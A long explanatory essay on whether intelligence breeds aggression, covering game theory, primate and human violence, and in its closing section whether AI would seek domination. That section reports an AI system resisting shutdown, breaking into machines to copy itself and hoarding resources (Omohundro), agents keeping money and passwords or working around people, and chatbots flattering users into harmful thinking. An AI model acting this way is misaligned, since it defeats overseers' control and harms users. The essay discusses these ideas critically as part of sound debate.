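An assessor that meets a hawk gains 4 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 2. A hawk that meets an assessor gains 4 when it is stronger, because the assessor gives way, but loses 10 when it is weaker.

In the population with 40% hawks, the first assessor earns 2.6 per encounter while everyone else earns 1.2. Assessors do better than doves against every opponent, so the doves die out. Hawks do better than assessors only against doves, so they die out too. Eventually only assessors remain. Because of their better judgement, they never fight, so none are injured and each earns 2 on average.

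Aggression in the wider sense remains, though. The weaker assessor gives way because the stronger one would attack, so the strong still take the prize by threat, which is dominance. Avoiding fights also depends on good judgement. If each animal were right only 80% of the time, the stronger would attack correctly and the weaker mistakenly in 16% of encounters, the same rate at which hawk meets hawk in the original population.

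Animals don't need much intelligence to judge whether they would lose a fight. When two funnel-web spiders compete for a web, they vibrate it. The vibrations reveal which spider is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Researchers have turned a likely loser into a winner by gluing a small lead weight to its back.

Cleverer animals might pretend to be reckless. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that if animals avoid reckless fighters, an animal can benefit from faking an uncontrollable rage, and its rivals can then benefit from calling its bluff. Other elephants avoid a bull in musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression. His signal may be more convincing than a show of rage because a dark fluid runs down his face, which a calm bull can't fake.

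An animal can also learn about a rival by watching it fight another animal. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, added such bystanders to the hawk-dove game and found that selection favours some eavesdropping when the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize. Bystanders can use what they see to avoid dangerous opponents. But an audience may also give animals an extra reason to fight, since those who see an animal win may give way to it later.

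### Several against one

If several animals attack a lone rival, the harm each expects from a defeat might fall from 10 to 1 because of their numbers. Even if they won only half their fights, an attack on a rival who fought back would bring an average gain of (4 − 1)/2, or 1.5, instead of −3. If three attackers had to divide a single prize of 4, each would still gain about 0.17 on average. That is better than retreating, which gains nothing, and in practice the attackers would win far more than half the time.

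Wrangham (1999), in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, called this the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. He proposed that killing between neighbouring groups evolves if and only if the groups are hostile to each other and one party is sometimes so much stronger than another that it can attack with impunity. Selection then favours animals that look for such opportunities.

Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, explain why the second condition holds in some species and not others. Chimpanzees and mobile hunter-gatherers defend group territories but search for food in parties that split up and rejoin, so a large party may come across a lone member of a neighbouring group. The attackers can benefit even if the victim is carrying nothing they want, because each killing shrinks the neighbouring group and makes it easier to beat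 in later contests over land, food or mates.

The attackers in this account judge the odds before they fight. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes experiments in which researchers played the call of a strange male to wild chimpanzees. It reports that only parties with at least three adult males approached the sound, and that chimpanzees seem to take on a contest when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1. An animal that can judge strength well enough to avoid attacking an equal can also recognise when an attack is safe. In the game between two animals, this ability led to peace because the weaker one could leave, but a chimpanzee surrounded by five others can't.

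This kind of attack doesn't require anything like human intelligence either. Wrangham notes that lions, wolves and spotted hyenas can also kill adults of their own species at very little risk to themselves. Human planning lowers the risk further. According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, people who can agree on a victim and a plan can kill even an intimidating fighter at exceptionally low risk. They can do this within their own group, so they don't have to wait until they encounter a stranger.

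### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

People who risk their lives in battle are hard to explain if attackers only fight when it is safe. A fighter may die, while everyone in his group shares the gains from victory. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates how natural selection could still favour such people.

Their population has 20 groups of 26 people, a quarter of whom move to another group in each generation. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant, and inherits the two traits separately. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 for the group, and get back only a twenty-sixth of that benefit. Parochial people are hostile to outsiders and miss the benefits that tolerant people get from peaceful dealings with other groups. Both altruism and parochialism are therefore disadvantages within the group.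 Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, give the rules for war. Suppose that fighters make up 60% of one group and 40% of another, and that relations between the two are hostile. The steps are then:

1. War breaks out with a probability equal to the difference between the groups, here 20%.
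2. The group with more fighters wins with a probability of 60%. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.
3. Whatever the result, each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying.
4. If one side wins, each remaining member of the losing group has a 50% chance of dying, which is 2.5 times the difference in fighters.
5. Children of the winning group replace the dead.

The simulations started without altruists or parochial people and ran for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of that time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were fighters and 24% of dealings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were fighters and three-quarters of dealings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and could also switch back.

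Altruism and parochialism could spread only together, because most wars were between a group with many fighters and a group with few, so the benefits of victory went largely to other fighters. An individual fighter would still have left more offspring by being selfish or tolerant. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of what Choi and Bowles considered realistic for early humans. Larger groups and more migration made the groups more alike, which made both fighters and war deaths rarer.

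Wrangham and Glowacki disagree about the self-sacrifice. They think people are by nature as cautious in war as chimpanzees, and that soldiers take greater risks because their societies reward, punish or force them. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found the genes in their model, and that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. The mechanism may not need genes. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* points out that customs and institutions can evolve in the same way, with competition between groups supporting cooperation within each group.

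This simulation shows that competition between groups can select for aggression without selecting for intelligence, provided that groups can win by fighting. It also shows that cooperation is not always the opposite of aggression. The simulated people don't plan, judge or learn, so the simulation can't show what intelligence adds to war.

Aggression between groups also depends on who decides whether to fight. *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies* models the hawk-dove game with groups instead of individuals as players, and finds that groups whose leaders decide alone are more warlike than groups whose members share the decision. A leader can start a fight for private gain while others suffer much of the harm.

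### Alliances against the strongest

Alliances can also make aggression a disadvantage for bullies within a group. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, worked out when this would select for milder animals. In his models, two out of three animals come into conflict, and the third decides whether to help one of them. An animal's chance of winning depends on its strength. Two allies' combined strength is the sum of their individual strengths multiplied by s, which measures how well they fight together.

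Ihara compared three kinds of prize. If each ally gets the full prize, as when both rise in rank, a helper does best to support the stronger of the two opponents. The strongest animal still gets the most, as long as help never hinders the animal receiving it. If the allies split the prize equally, the helper still does best to support the stronger opponent, but the strongest animal can end up with less than the second strongest because it has to share.

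The results change when allies divide a fixed prize, such as matings, according to their strength. A strong ally makes victory more likely but takes a larger share. If s is large enough, a helper does better with a weak ally, and the two weaker animals may unite against the strongest. For animals with strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and almost no cost to losing, Ihara's equations give these average shares of the prize:

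| Strength | Share when nobody helps | Share with alliances (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 31% |
| 4 | 34% | 36% |
| 3 | 27% | 34% |

Being the strongest has become a disadvantage. In general this can happen only if s, the factor by which two allies fight better than their separate strengths would suggest, is greater than 1 + 3k, where k is the harm from losing divided by the value of the prize. If the harm is a fifth of the prize's value, s must be greater than 1.6. Selection for less aggression could then reinforce itself, because milder animals injure each other less, which lowers k.

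Fighting that does little harm to the fighters therefore has opposite effects in different settings. In the hawk-dove game everyone becomes a hawk, while in Ihara's model weak allies can more easily bring down the strongest individual. Because the allies also attack, selection removes the individual bully's aggression but not that of the group that unites against him.

Ihara suggests that the small canine teeth of *Ardipithecus*, an early relative of humans, might have resulted from such alliances. The alliances would then have begun long before the human brain grew. Wrangham thinks that people could coordinate to kill bullies only once they had language, and that these killings then made humans milder. Neither has direct evidence of how often this happened. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham as saying that calculating past rates of execution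 is impossible.

Among living primates, alliances often support stronger animals. Ihara's own survey includes 128 alliances between male crested macaques, of which only 16 united lower-ranking males against a higher-ranking one. He assumes that animals know each other's strength and choose the ally who benefits them most, but real animals often help their friends.

### The price of an attack and its target

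Theory predicts that intelligence changes what an attacker stands to lose and which targets are worth attacking, but not that it generally raises or lowers aggression. Among animals that meet one to one and can retreat, better judgement should mean fewer bloody fights. If the same animals live beside hostile neighbours and can catch one alone, better planning should mean more one-sided killings. Within a group, the ability to form alliances may protect weaker members from a bully or help dominant ones keep their rank.

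This can all happen even if intelligence creates no wish to attack. Intelligence also can't make an attack worthwhile when there is nothing to gain (when V is zero). But LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligence, like horns, creates no wish to dominate needs a qualification. In these models, anything that reduces what an attacker stands to lose can make attacks more common, because selection then favours the animals that attack.

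## Are more intelligent animals, or people, more aggressive?

The limited data on real animals and people agree with the evolutionary models that intelligence and aggression do not consistently rise together. Among mammals, killing is more common in social and territorial species, and men who score higher on intelligence tests are less likely to have been convicted of violence. The main evidence against this is a comparison of primates in which females of larger-brained species had more frequent conflicts. Most researchers who compared aggression across species did not measure intelligence, so a weak link could still exist.

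### Killing among mammals

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, compiled causes of death for 1,024 mammal species. For each species, they calculated the share of deaths caused by other members of the species, including through infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups. They found such killing in almost 40% of the species, including hamsters and horses, but it accounted for only about 0.3% of deaths overall.

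Related species tended to kill their own kind at similar rates. Primates killed each other relatively often, while bats, whales, rabbits and hares rarely did. Meerkats, small mongooses that raise their young cooperatively, had the highest rate, at almost one death in five. Meerkats and whales don't fit the idea that intelligence leads to killing. Some whales have the largest brains of any animal, although biologists can seldom watch what whales do to each other underwater.

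Social species killed more than solitary ones, and territorial species more than non-territorial ones. Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence* attributes this to constant contact with companions or neighbours, which gives animals more occasions for conflict.

Gómez and colleagues predicted from humans' position in the mammal family tree that other people should cause about 2% of human deaths. That is almost seven times the figure for mammals as a whole, but the excess seems to be much older than human intelligence. The same method gives 2.3% for the tiny-brained animals around the origin of the primates and 1.8% for the ancestor of the apes. These ancestral figures are estimates based on living species.

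The analysis did not include brain size, so it can't rule out a separate effect of intelligence. It also combines acts as different as infanticide and raids on neighbouring groups in one percentage. A male can kill an infant without the allies or planning that a raid requires.

### Quarrels and killings in 100 kinds of primate

Most aggression isn't lethal. If chases and threats are the first steps towards killing, the most quarrelsome species should also be the most deadly. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) tested this on 100 kinds of group-living primate, including humans. It left out captive animals and animals that people feed, because captivity and feeding change behaviour. The data came from studies from 1950 to 2022 and from 39 researchers who answered a survey.

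Majolo and colleagues separated five types of aggression. Two were mild aggression between groups and mild aggression within a group, which included threats, chases, hits and bites that did not endanger life. The other three were killing adults of another group, killing adults of one's own group, and killing infants. The researchers had rates for mild aggression, but for killing they had only whether there was reliable evidence that a species had done it at least once.

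About half of all encounters between groups involved mild aggression. Within groups, an average individual directed mild aggression at another about once every six hours. Observers had recorded the killing of adults from other groups in 22% of species, the killing of adults within the group in 19%, and infanticide in 65%.

Species can resemble each other simply because they inherited a trait from the same ancestor. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that took the family tree into account and estimated how strongly each pair of traits had evolved together. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A fuller version of the model also controlled for group size, territoriality, leaf-eating, the ratio of males to females and the difference in size between the sexes. Some of its estimates were:

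| Pair of behaviours | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Killing adults between groups and within groups | 0.51 | 0.06 to 0.85 |
| Killing adults between groups and infanticide | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.79 |
| Killing adults within groups and infanticide | 0.31 | −0.20 to 0.76 |
| Mild aggression within groups and infanticide | 0.30 | −0.35 to 0.79 |
| Mild aggression and killing adults, both between groups | 0.13 | −0.48 to 0.65 |
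| Mild aggression and killing adults, both within groups | 0.07 | −0.53 to 0.63 |

Majolo and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of killing evolved together to a moderate degree, especially in males, while mild aggression was only weakly related to killing. Frequent mild aggression in a species therefore does not necessarily mean frequent killing. They got similar results from five versions of the data that handled uncertain or varying reports differently.

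The paper's subtitle calls this a "decoupling", which is rather strong. The intervals for mild aggression are so wide that a moderate link with killing remains possible. In the full model, mild aggression within groups and the killing of adults were also about equally closely related to infanticide. The yes-or-no measure is also crude, because a species with one known killing in fifty years counts the same as one that kills regularly, and researchers have watched some species for far longer than others.

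Majolo and colleagues didn't include brain size as a variable, so their study doesn't test whether more intelligent primates kill more. They suggest that intelligence could help with killing adults, since attackers benefit from cooperating, choosing a place for an ambush and bringing enough companions. They think that most primates, though perhaps not chimpanzees, kill adults without planning, when a victim happens to be alone. Intelligence might then have more effect on how often a species kills than on whether it kills at all, but the researchers had too little data to compare rates.

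### Brain size and conflict between females

Cowl and Shultz (2017), in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, directly tested whether brain size is related to milder conflict, using data from 45 wild populations of 23 species. Agonism is a wider term than aggression because it includes submission, such as moving away when another animal approaches. They counted only agonism between females, and average rates ranged from less than one event per 100 hours to almost three per hour.

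Females of species with larger brains took part in more conflicts, and so did females in larger groups. Together, brain size and group size accounted for 47% of the variation between populations. The size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain gave a similar result.

Cowl and Shultz then worked out how often each pair of females came into conflict. If a female has one conflict an hour, she has one with each possible opponent every four hours on average in a group with four opponents, and every twenty hours in a group with twenty. Conflict per pair fell as groups grew larger and had no reliable association with brain size.

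This does not show that intelligence made these females aggressive. A female who constantly gives way to others has a high rate of agonism without attacking anyone. Frequent conflict could also have favoured larger brains, as the Machiavellian version of the social intelligence hypothesis would predict. Cowl and Shultz suggest that primates use their brains to offset the effects of competition.

Diet doesn't provide a common cause of intelligence and aggression either. It is one of the better predictors of brain size in primates, but *Rates of agonism among female primates* (2013) found that it predicted conflict between females only weakly, and less well than group size did. Intelligence also seems to have little to do with ganging up on others. *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates* (2014) compared 86 groups from 38 species and found no evolutionary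 association between cognitive measures and how often males formed coalitions.

### Chimpanzees with enemies next door

Chimpanzees are highly intelligent and sometimes kill each other. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, including some inferred or suspected rather than observed, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Males made up 92% of the chimpanzee attackers, and about two-thirds of the killings were between communities. In those attacks, attackers typically outnumbered victims eight to one, as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts.

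Wilson and colleagues found that chimpanzee communities killed more when they had more males and lived at higher population densities. Human disturbance, such as feeding the chimpanzees or destroying their forests, did not explain the differences between communities.

Killing can benefit a chimpanzee community, as it did at Ngogo, in Uganda. The community's territory grew by 22% after a series of attacks that killed 21 chimpanzees, according to Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025). Nautilus' *Did a Violent Land Grab Give These Chimps a Leg Up* reports that females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. The risk that an infant would die before age three fell from 41% to 8%, according to Live Science's *A decade-long chimp war ended in a baby boom for the victors*.

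*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025), the paper behind these reports, attributes the extra births mainly to mothers being better fed, since they had more land and less competition for food. Infants may also have been safer because there were fewer neighbours left who might kill them. The study compares one community before and after its expansion, so other changes could have contributed. Still, it is good evidence that selection could favour such attacks, even if no chimpanzee foresees the extra infants.

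The same community, which had 150 to 200 members and had held together through two decades of research, became polarized in 2015 and had permanently split by 2018. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the new Western group attacked former companions in the Central group. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) puts the death toll at 24 or more, including seven adult males, whereas Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives 24 as the number of attacks.

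Splits like this may happen only once in 500 years, according to Mongabay. Science Media Centre Spain points out that the only earlier known case, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, involved chimpanzees that people had fed. Between 2015 and 2018, relationships among the Ngogo chimpanzees changed, though the animals didn't become more intelligent, and some of them began to treat old companions as they had previously treated strangers.

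Habitat may also affect aggression. Chimpanzees on the savannah have larger ranges and more scattered food than those in forests, so some researchers expected them to be less territorial. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* (Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues, 2023) describes the first known killing between savannah communities, in which males in western Tanzania killed the infant of an unfamiliar female. Such killings may be rare on the savannah, but few researchers have followed savannah chimpanzees long enough to tell.

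### Bonobos, orangutans and octopuses

Bonobos are chimpanzees' closest relatives and have brains of similar size. In *Differences in the cognitive skills of bonobos and chimpanzees* (2010), Herrmann, Hare and colleagues found that chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes, while bonobos did better on some tasks that involved understanding other minds. Neither species is clearly more intelligent, so if intelligence determined aggression, the two species should be about equally aggressive.

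Bonobos and chimpanzees differ in aggression, but bonobos are not gentler in every way. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues followed individual males of both species for long periods in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024). Bonobo males were aggressive towards other males 2.8 times as often as chimpanzee males were, and physically fought them about three times as often. But males acted together in about 13% of the chimpanzee cases and only 1% of the bonobo cases. Bonobo males also attacked females less, probably because females often outrank them.

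Male chimpanzees need each other as allies against rivals and neighbours, which may give them a reason to avoid fighting within their own community. Bonobo males compete more as individuals and fight each other more often than chimpanzee males do. Yet bonobo communities often spend long periods together peacefully, and bonobos hardly ever kill. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026) reports a case of lethal violence when two groups met. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) finds that the two species differ in which sex they target, not in how aggressive they are.

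Orangutans, which LeCun cites as intelligent animals with no wish to dominate, spend much of their time alone, so they don't form groups that could raid their neighbours. But adult males sometimes fight fiercely over females, and males often force females to mate. *The dark side of the red ape* (Marzec, Kunz and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack in which a female, with a male's help, fatally injured another female. Living alone seems to reduce orangutans' opportunities for aggression without removing their capacity for it.

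Octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from vertebrates. The last common ancestor of the two groups lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. Octopuses can solve puzzles and learn quickly, but most species live alone and die soon after breeding. This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence requires a complex social life.

Many octopuses eat smaller members of their own species, so they don't support the idea that intelligent animals that live alone are peaceful. Octopuses that live close together settle some disputes by display. For *Signal use by octopuses in agonistic interactions*, Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Lawrence (2016) filmed octopuses at a crowded site in Australia. An octopus that turned dark and stood tall was more likely to press an attack, while paler octopuses tended to retreat. When two dark octopuses met, they were more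 likely to grapple. Like funnel-web spiders, octopuses seem able to avoid some fights by judging their opponent.

Intelligence, social life and aggression can vary separately. Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar intelligence and group sizes but differ in lethal violence. Octopuses are intelligent and aggressive but have little social life.

### Guppies with larger brains

Species differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what a larger brain does to an animal's temperament, but an experiment can come closer. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, from parents with relatively large or small brains. After two generations, the two lines differed in brain size by about 9%. *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy reveals costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain* (2013) reports that large-brained females did better at a learning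 task involving numbers, and that large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young.

The team then tested the fish's personalities in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation between brain size and proactive personality in the guppy* (2014). Large-brained guppies explored an unfamiliar tank more and got used to it sooner. Large-brained females were also bolder than small-brained females. When confined, large-brained fish released less of the stress hormone cortisol. They were slower to eat from a new source of food, which the researchers interpret as a lack of flexibility.

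"Proactive" in the title describes an animal that is bold, active and less easily stressed, not one that plans attacks. None of the three tests measured aggression. A bold fish might be more willing to fight, but that depends on its history. In *Exposure to predation generates personality in threespined sticklebacks* (2007), Alison Bell and Andrew Sih found that boldness and aggression became linked in the fish after a predator had eaten some of the group. The guppy experiment shows that selection on brain size can change temperament, but not that it makes animals aggressive.

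### Intelligence test scores and violence in people

The largest studies of people find less violence among those with higher intelligence test scores. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the association between general cognitive ability and violent crime caused by family-level confounders?*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Most had taken an intelligence test at about 18, when the army assessed them for service. The researchers compared the men's scores with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009.

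Men with higher scores were less likely to have a conviction. The effect in the researchers' statistical model was −0.19, where zero means no relationship. Adjusting for the family's social and economic position during childhood barely changed it, to −0.18. These measures miss other differences between families, such as how parents treat their children, so the researchers also compared full brothers, who share a home and about half of the genes that vary between people. Among brothers, the effect shrank to −0.10.

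About half of the association seems to come from things that brothers share. The rest could mean that intelligence itself reduces violence, perhaps because it helps people do well at school, find work or think before they act. It could also come from differences between brothers, such as a head injury or attention problem that lowers test scores and leads to violence. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) also found more offending among Finnish men with lower scores, so the association is not limited to Sweden.

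Convictions are an imperfect measure of aggression, because more intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding arrest or may hire better lawyers. The registers also do not separate drunken fights from planned murders, so they provide little evidence about whether intelligence affects reactive and proactive aggression differently. They may omit the most destructive planned violence, because generals who plan invasions are rarely convicted for doing so.

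O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection*, combined 48 samples of people who had taken tests of intelligence and of three unpleasant traits: Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate others), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsive behaviour). None of the three had a consistent relationship with intelligence.

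Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, which means that intelligence explains only about half a percent of the differences in psychopathy. Intelligence had a small positive relationship with the interpersonal part of psychopathy, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, and a negative one with the part that covers shallow emotion and lack of remorse. More intelligent people may therefore be slightly better at manipulating others, or slightly more given to it, without being more callous.

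Intelligence can also help people cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into groups with higher and lower intelligence test scores and had them play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The higher-scoring groups came to cooperate considerably more in games where cheating brought a quick gain but a later loss. This result is consistent with the idea that intelligence helps people see when hostility will hurt them more than it helps, although withholding cooperation isn't aggression.

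### Mild tempers and planned killings

Humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees but lose their tempers much less often. Wrangham reports that aggressive conflict within groups is between 100 and 1,000 times less frequent among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. The difference is much smaller for killings between groups, where he puts the death rates of mobile hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees within a factor of about ten of each other.

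His explanation is that humans have a low tendency towards reactive aggression and a high tendency towards proactive aggression. People seldom attack on impulse, but they can plan a killing calmly. If this is right, whether humans are an aggressive species depends on the kind of aggression.

Wrangham attributes the mild temper to self-domestication, selection against reactive aggression within a population, without a breeder. The idea comes from similarities between people and domestic animals. When Soviet researchers bred silver foxes and mink only for tameness, the animals also developed other traits common among domestic mammals. Archaeologists use four such traits to identify domestic animals from their bones: a smaller body, a shorter face with smaller teeth, less difference between males and females, and a smaller braincase.

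All four appear in *Homo sapiens*. The oldest fossils that scientists usually assign to the species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have short faces and small teeth. Wrangham therefore thinks selection against reactive aggression began more than 300,000 years ago. He also cites studies in which living men with relatively narrow faces tended to be less reactively aggressive.

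If milder animals have smaller brains, selection for mildness might have made humans less intelligent. Human skulls did shrink, but only towards the end of the last ice age, long after the face had changed, and researchers dispute the significance of the shrinkage. The human record therefore shows no simple relationship between intelligence and mildness.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) question this comparison in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They trace the Soviet foxes back to Canadian fur farms, where people had already bred foxes for decades. Some of the traits attributed to selection for tameness existed there before the experiment began. If domestic animals don't reliably share a set of bodily changes, a short human face is much weaker evidence of a milder temper.

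Even researchers who accept that humans became milder disagree about why. Wrangham reviews nine explanations and prefers one in which language allowed weaker men to plan the killing of bullies. Some of its rivals are:

- Women preferred less aggressive men. Wrangham objects that male chimpanzees and baboons can often force females to mate, so a preference would have had little effect until men had already become milder.
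- Groups whose members got on well won more wars. But chimpanzee males are violent within their communities as well as between them, and human societies with more war tend to have more personal violence, not less.
- Larger brains gave people more self-control. Species with larger brains do tend to control their impulses better, but Wrangham thinks this fails to explain what stopped violent men from having the most children.

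The self-control explanation matters most here because it would make intelligence a direct cause of lower reactive aggression. Wrangham's objection shows that self-control may not be enough by itself, but it could still have played a part. His own explanation also has a weakness, since nobody knows when people could speak well enough to plot. It also gives intelligence two opposite effects, because the ability to plan killings would have made people less inclined to lash out.

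### How old is war?

Wrangham thinks human war developed from something much older that resembled chimpanzee raids. The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes disagrees. He argues that cooperation and creativity shaped human evolution more than violence did, and that good evidence of large-scale killing between groups appears only late in the archaeological record. On this view, war arose from conditions such as settled life, property and inequality rather than from a habit inherited from apes.

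The main evidence that war began late comes from skeletons. Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli's *The Prehistory of Warfare* (2013) reviewed reports on more than 2,900 skeletons from over 400 sites, all at least 10,000 years old. It found very few signs of violence outside a cemetery at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan. A second argument comes from studies of living hunter-gatherers. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg's *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 such societies. Lone attackers committed more than half of them, and many were executions, accidents or the result of personal quarrels rather than acts of war.

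Defenders of an older date reply that a spear through the stomach may leave no mark on a bone, and that few skeletons survive from before 10,000 years ago. Group violence also did not require farming. *Inter-group violence among early Holocene hunter-gatherers of West Turkana, Kenya* (Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues, 2016) describes the remains at Nataruk of at least 27 hunter-gatherers from about 10,000 years ago, several with arrow wounds or crushed skulls. Other archaeologists dispute whether some of those injuries happened at death. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* describes the idea of a non-violent past as disproved, but the extent of violence among hunter-gatherers as still uncertain.

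Gómez and colleagues found that rates of lethal violence in prehistoric human populations were close to their prediction of 2%. Rates were higher in most later periods and fell sharply in modern times, with state societies below the prediction. The researchers warn that the figures vary widely within each period. Their measure also includes murder, infanticide and execution, so it can't show when war began. But human intelligence can't have risen and fallen fast enough to explain these swings, which the researchers connect with changes in how people organized their societies.

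Both proposed dates for the origin of war count against the claim that human intelligence caused it. If war is only about 12,000 years old, people with brains as large as ours lived for more than 100,000 years without it. If it began with an ancestor shared by humans and chimpanzees, it began in apes with brains about a third the size of ours. Intelligence better explains the scale of later wars, which required people to make weapons, store food and direct thousands of fighters who had never met.

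## Would a machine without an evolutionary past want to dominate?

Intelligence and aggression do not consistently go together in animals or people. Even if they did, that would be a reason to fear machines only if the link held for intelligence of any origin. Several writers deny that it does, because natural selection gave animals their wish to dominate and AI systems have no such history. The main reply is that AI systems do lack this history but could do serious harm without any wish to dominate.

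### Drives that machines did not inherit

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that people who predict a robot takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributes tyrants and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that few of these people imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or rule anyone.

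LeCun and Zador also blame testosterone. In Scientific American they write that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight because only the strongest mate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online exchange about the article. In it, LeCun said that orangutans, which are not social, show no domination behaviour. He thinks the wish to dominate is a trait of social species, not of intelligence.

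Whether an animal fights seems to depend more on what it can win than on whether it lives in a group. Female elephants are more social than males, but the males do most of the fighting. Solitary animals can be aggressive too, since male orangutans fight over females and many octopuses eat each other. Intelligence still doesn't explain the difference in aggression, but a machine isn't safe merely because it isn't a social animal. A machine without testosterone lacks one cause of dominance, but there may be others.

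Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more detailed version of the argument:

1. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, so it needs a steady supply of energy and materials. If the supply stops, it dies.
2. Natural selection removed organisms that neglected this supply. The survivors have drives to stay alive, grow and reproduce.
3. Other organisms needed the same resources, so selection favoured taking as much as possible and keeping rivals away. In social animals this led to struggles over rank.
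4. An AI system does not maintain itself. The staff of a data centre keep it running, and if the power failed, it would stop without trying to get the power back.
5. An AI system's goals come from its users, and people keep the systems they find useful. This favours systems that submit to their users and even flatter them.

Heylighen concludes that people need not worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate them. He is more concerned about flattery from chatbots, which have encouraged some users in paranoid or suicidal thinking.

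His account of animals is a little too harsh. Competition doesn't always favour taking as much as possible, and in the hawk-dove game it can preserve doves indefinitely. His account of AI fits a chatbot that does nothing between questions, but it doesn't fit as well for an agent that works on a task for days. Such an agent may need computing time, money and passwords, and it could act to keep them because the task requires them, even if it doesn't care about itself. Users also value an assistant that gets things done despite obstacles, which sometimes include other people.

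Language models have an indirect evolutionary past because they learn from the writing of people, who evolved. Selection among AI systems could also create new drives.

Pinker's essay also assumed that there was plenty of time to make AI safe. He called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected engineers to add safeguards as they went along, as the designers of table saws and cars had done. In Popular Science three years later, he described each existing system as an idiot savant that could do little outside its own task. That part of his argument is now outdated. Heylighen, who shares Pinker's conclusion, describes chatbots whose answers are almost indistinguishable from those of an intelligent person with very broad expertise.

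### Chess programs that got stronger

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), uses chess programs to test whether more intelligence brings a desire for control. Engineers have selected these programs for greater ability for decades, and the programs are now far stronger than any human grandmaster but no harder to control. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress, Boudry adds that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate.

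This is good evidence against the idea that ability alone produces a wish to dominate. But a chess program represents only the board and can only choose legal moves, so it has no information about the plug or the person reaching for it, and no way to affect either. Making it stronger improves its choice of moves but doesn't give it new kinds of action. A better test would increase the ability of a system that can represent the possibility of being switched off and can do something about it. Agents built from language models meet both conditions to some extent.

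### Harm without hostility

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues the opposite, that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. He imagines a chess-playing robot that can reason about the world as well as the board. Without special precautions, he predicts, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety.

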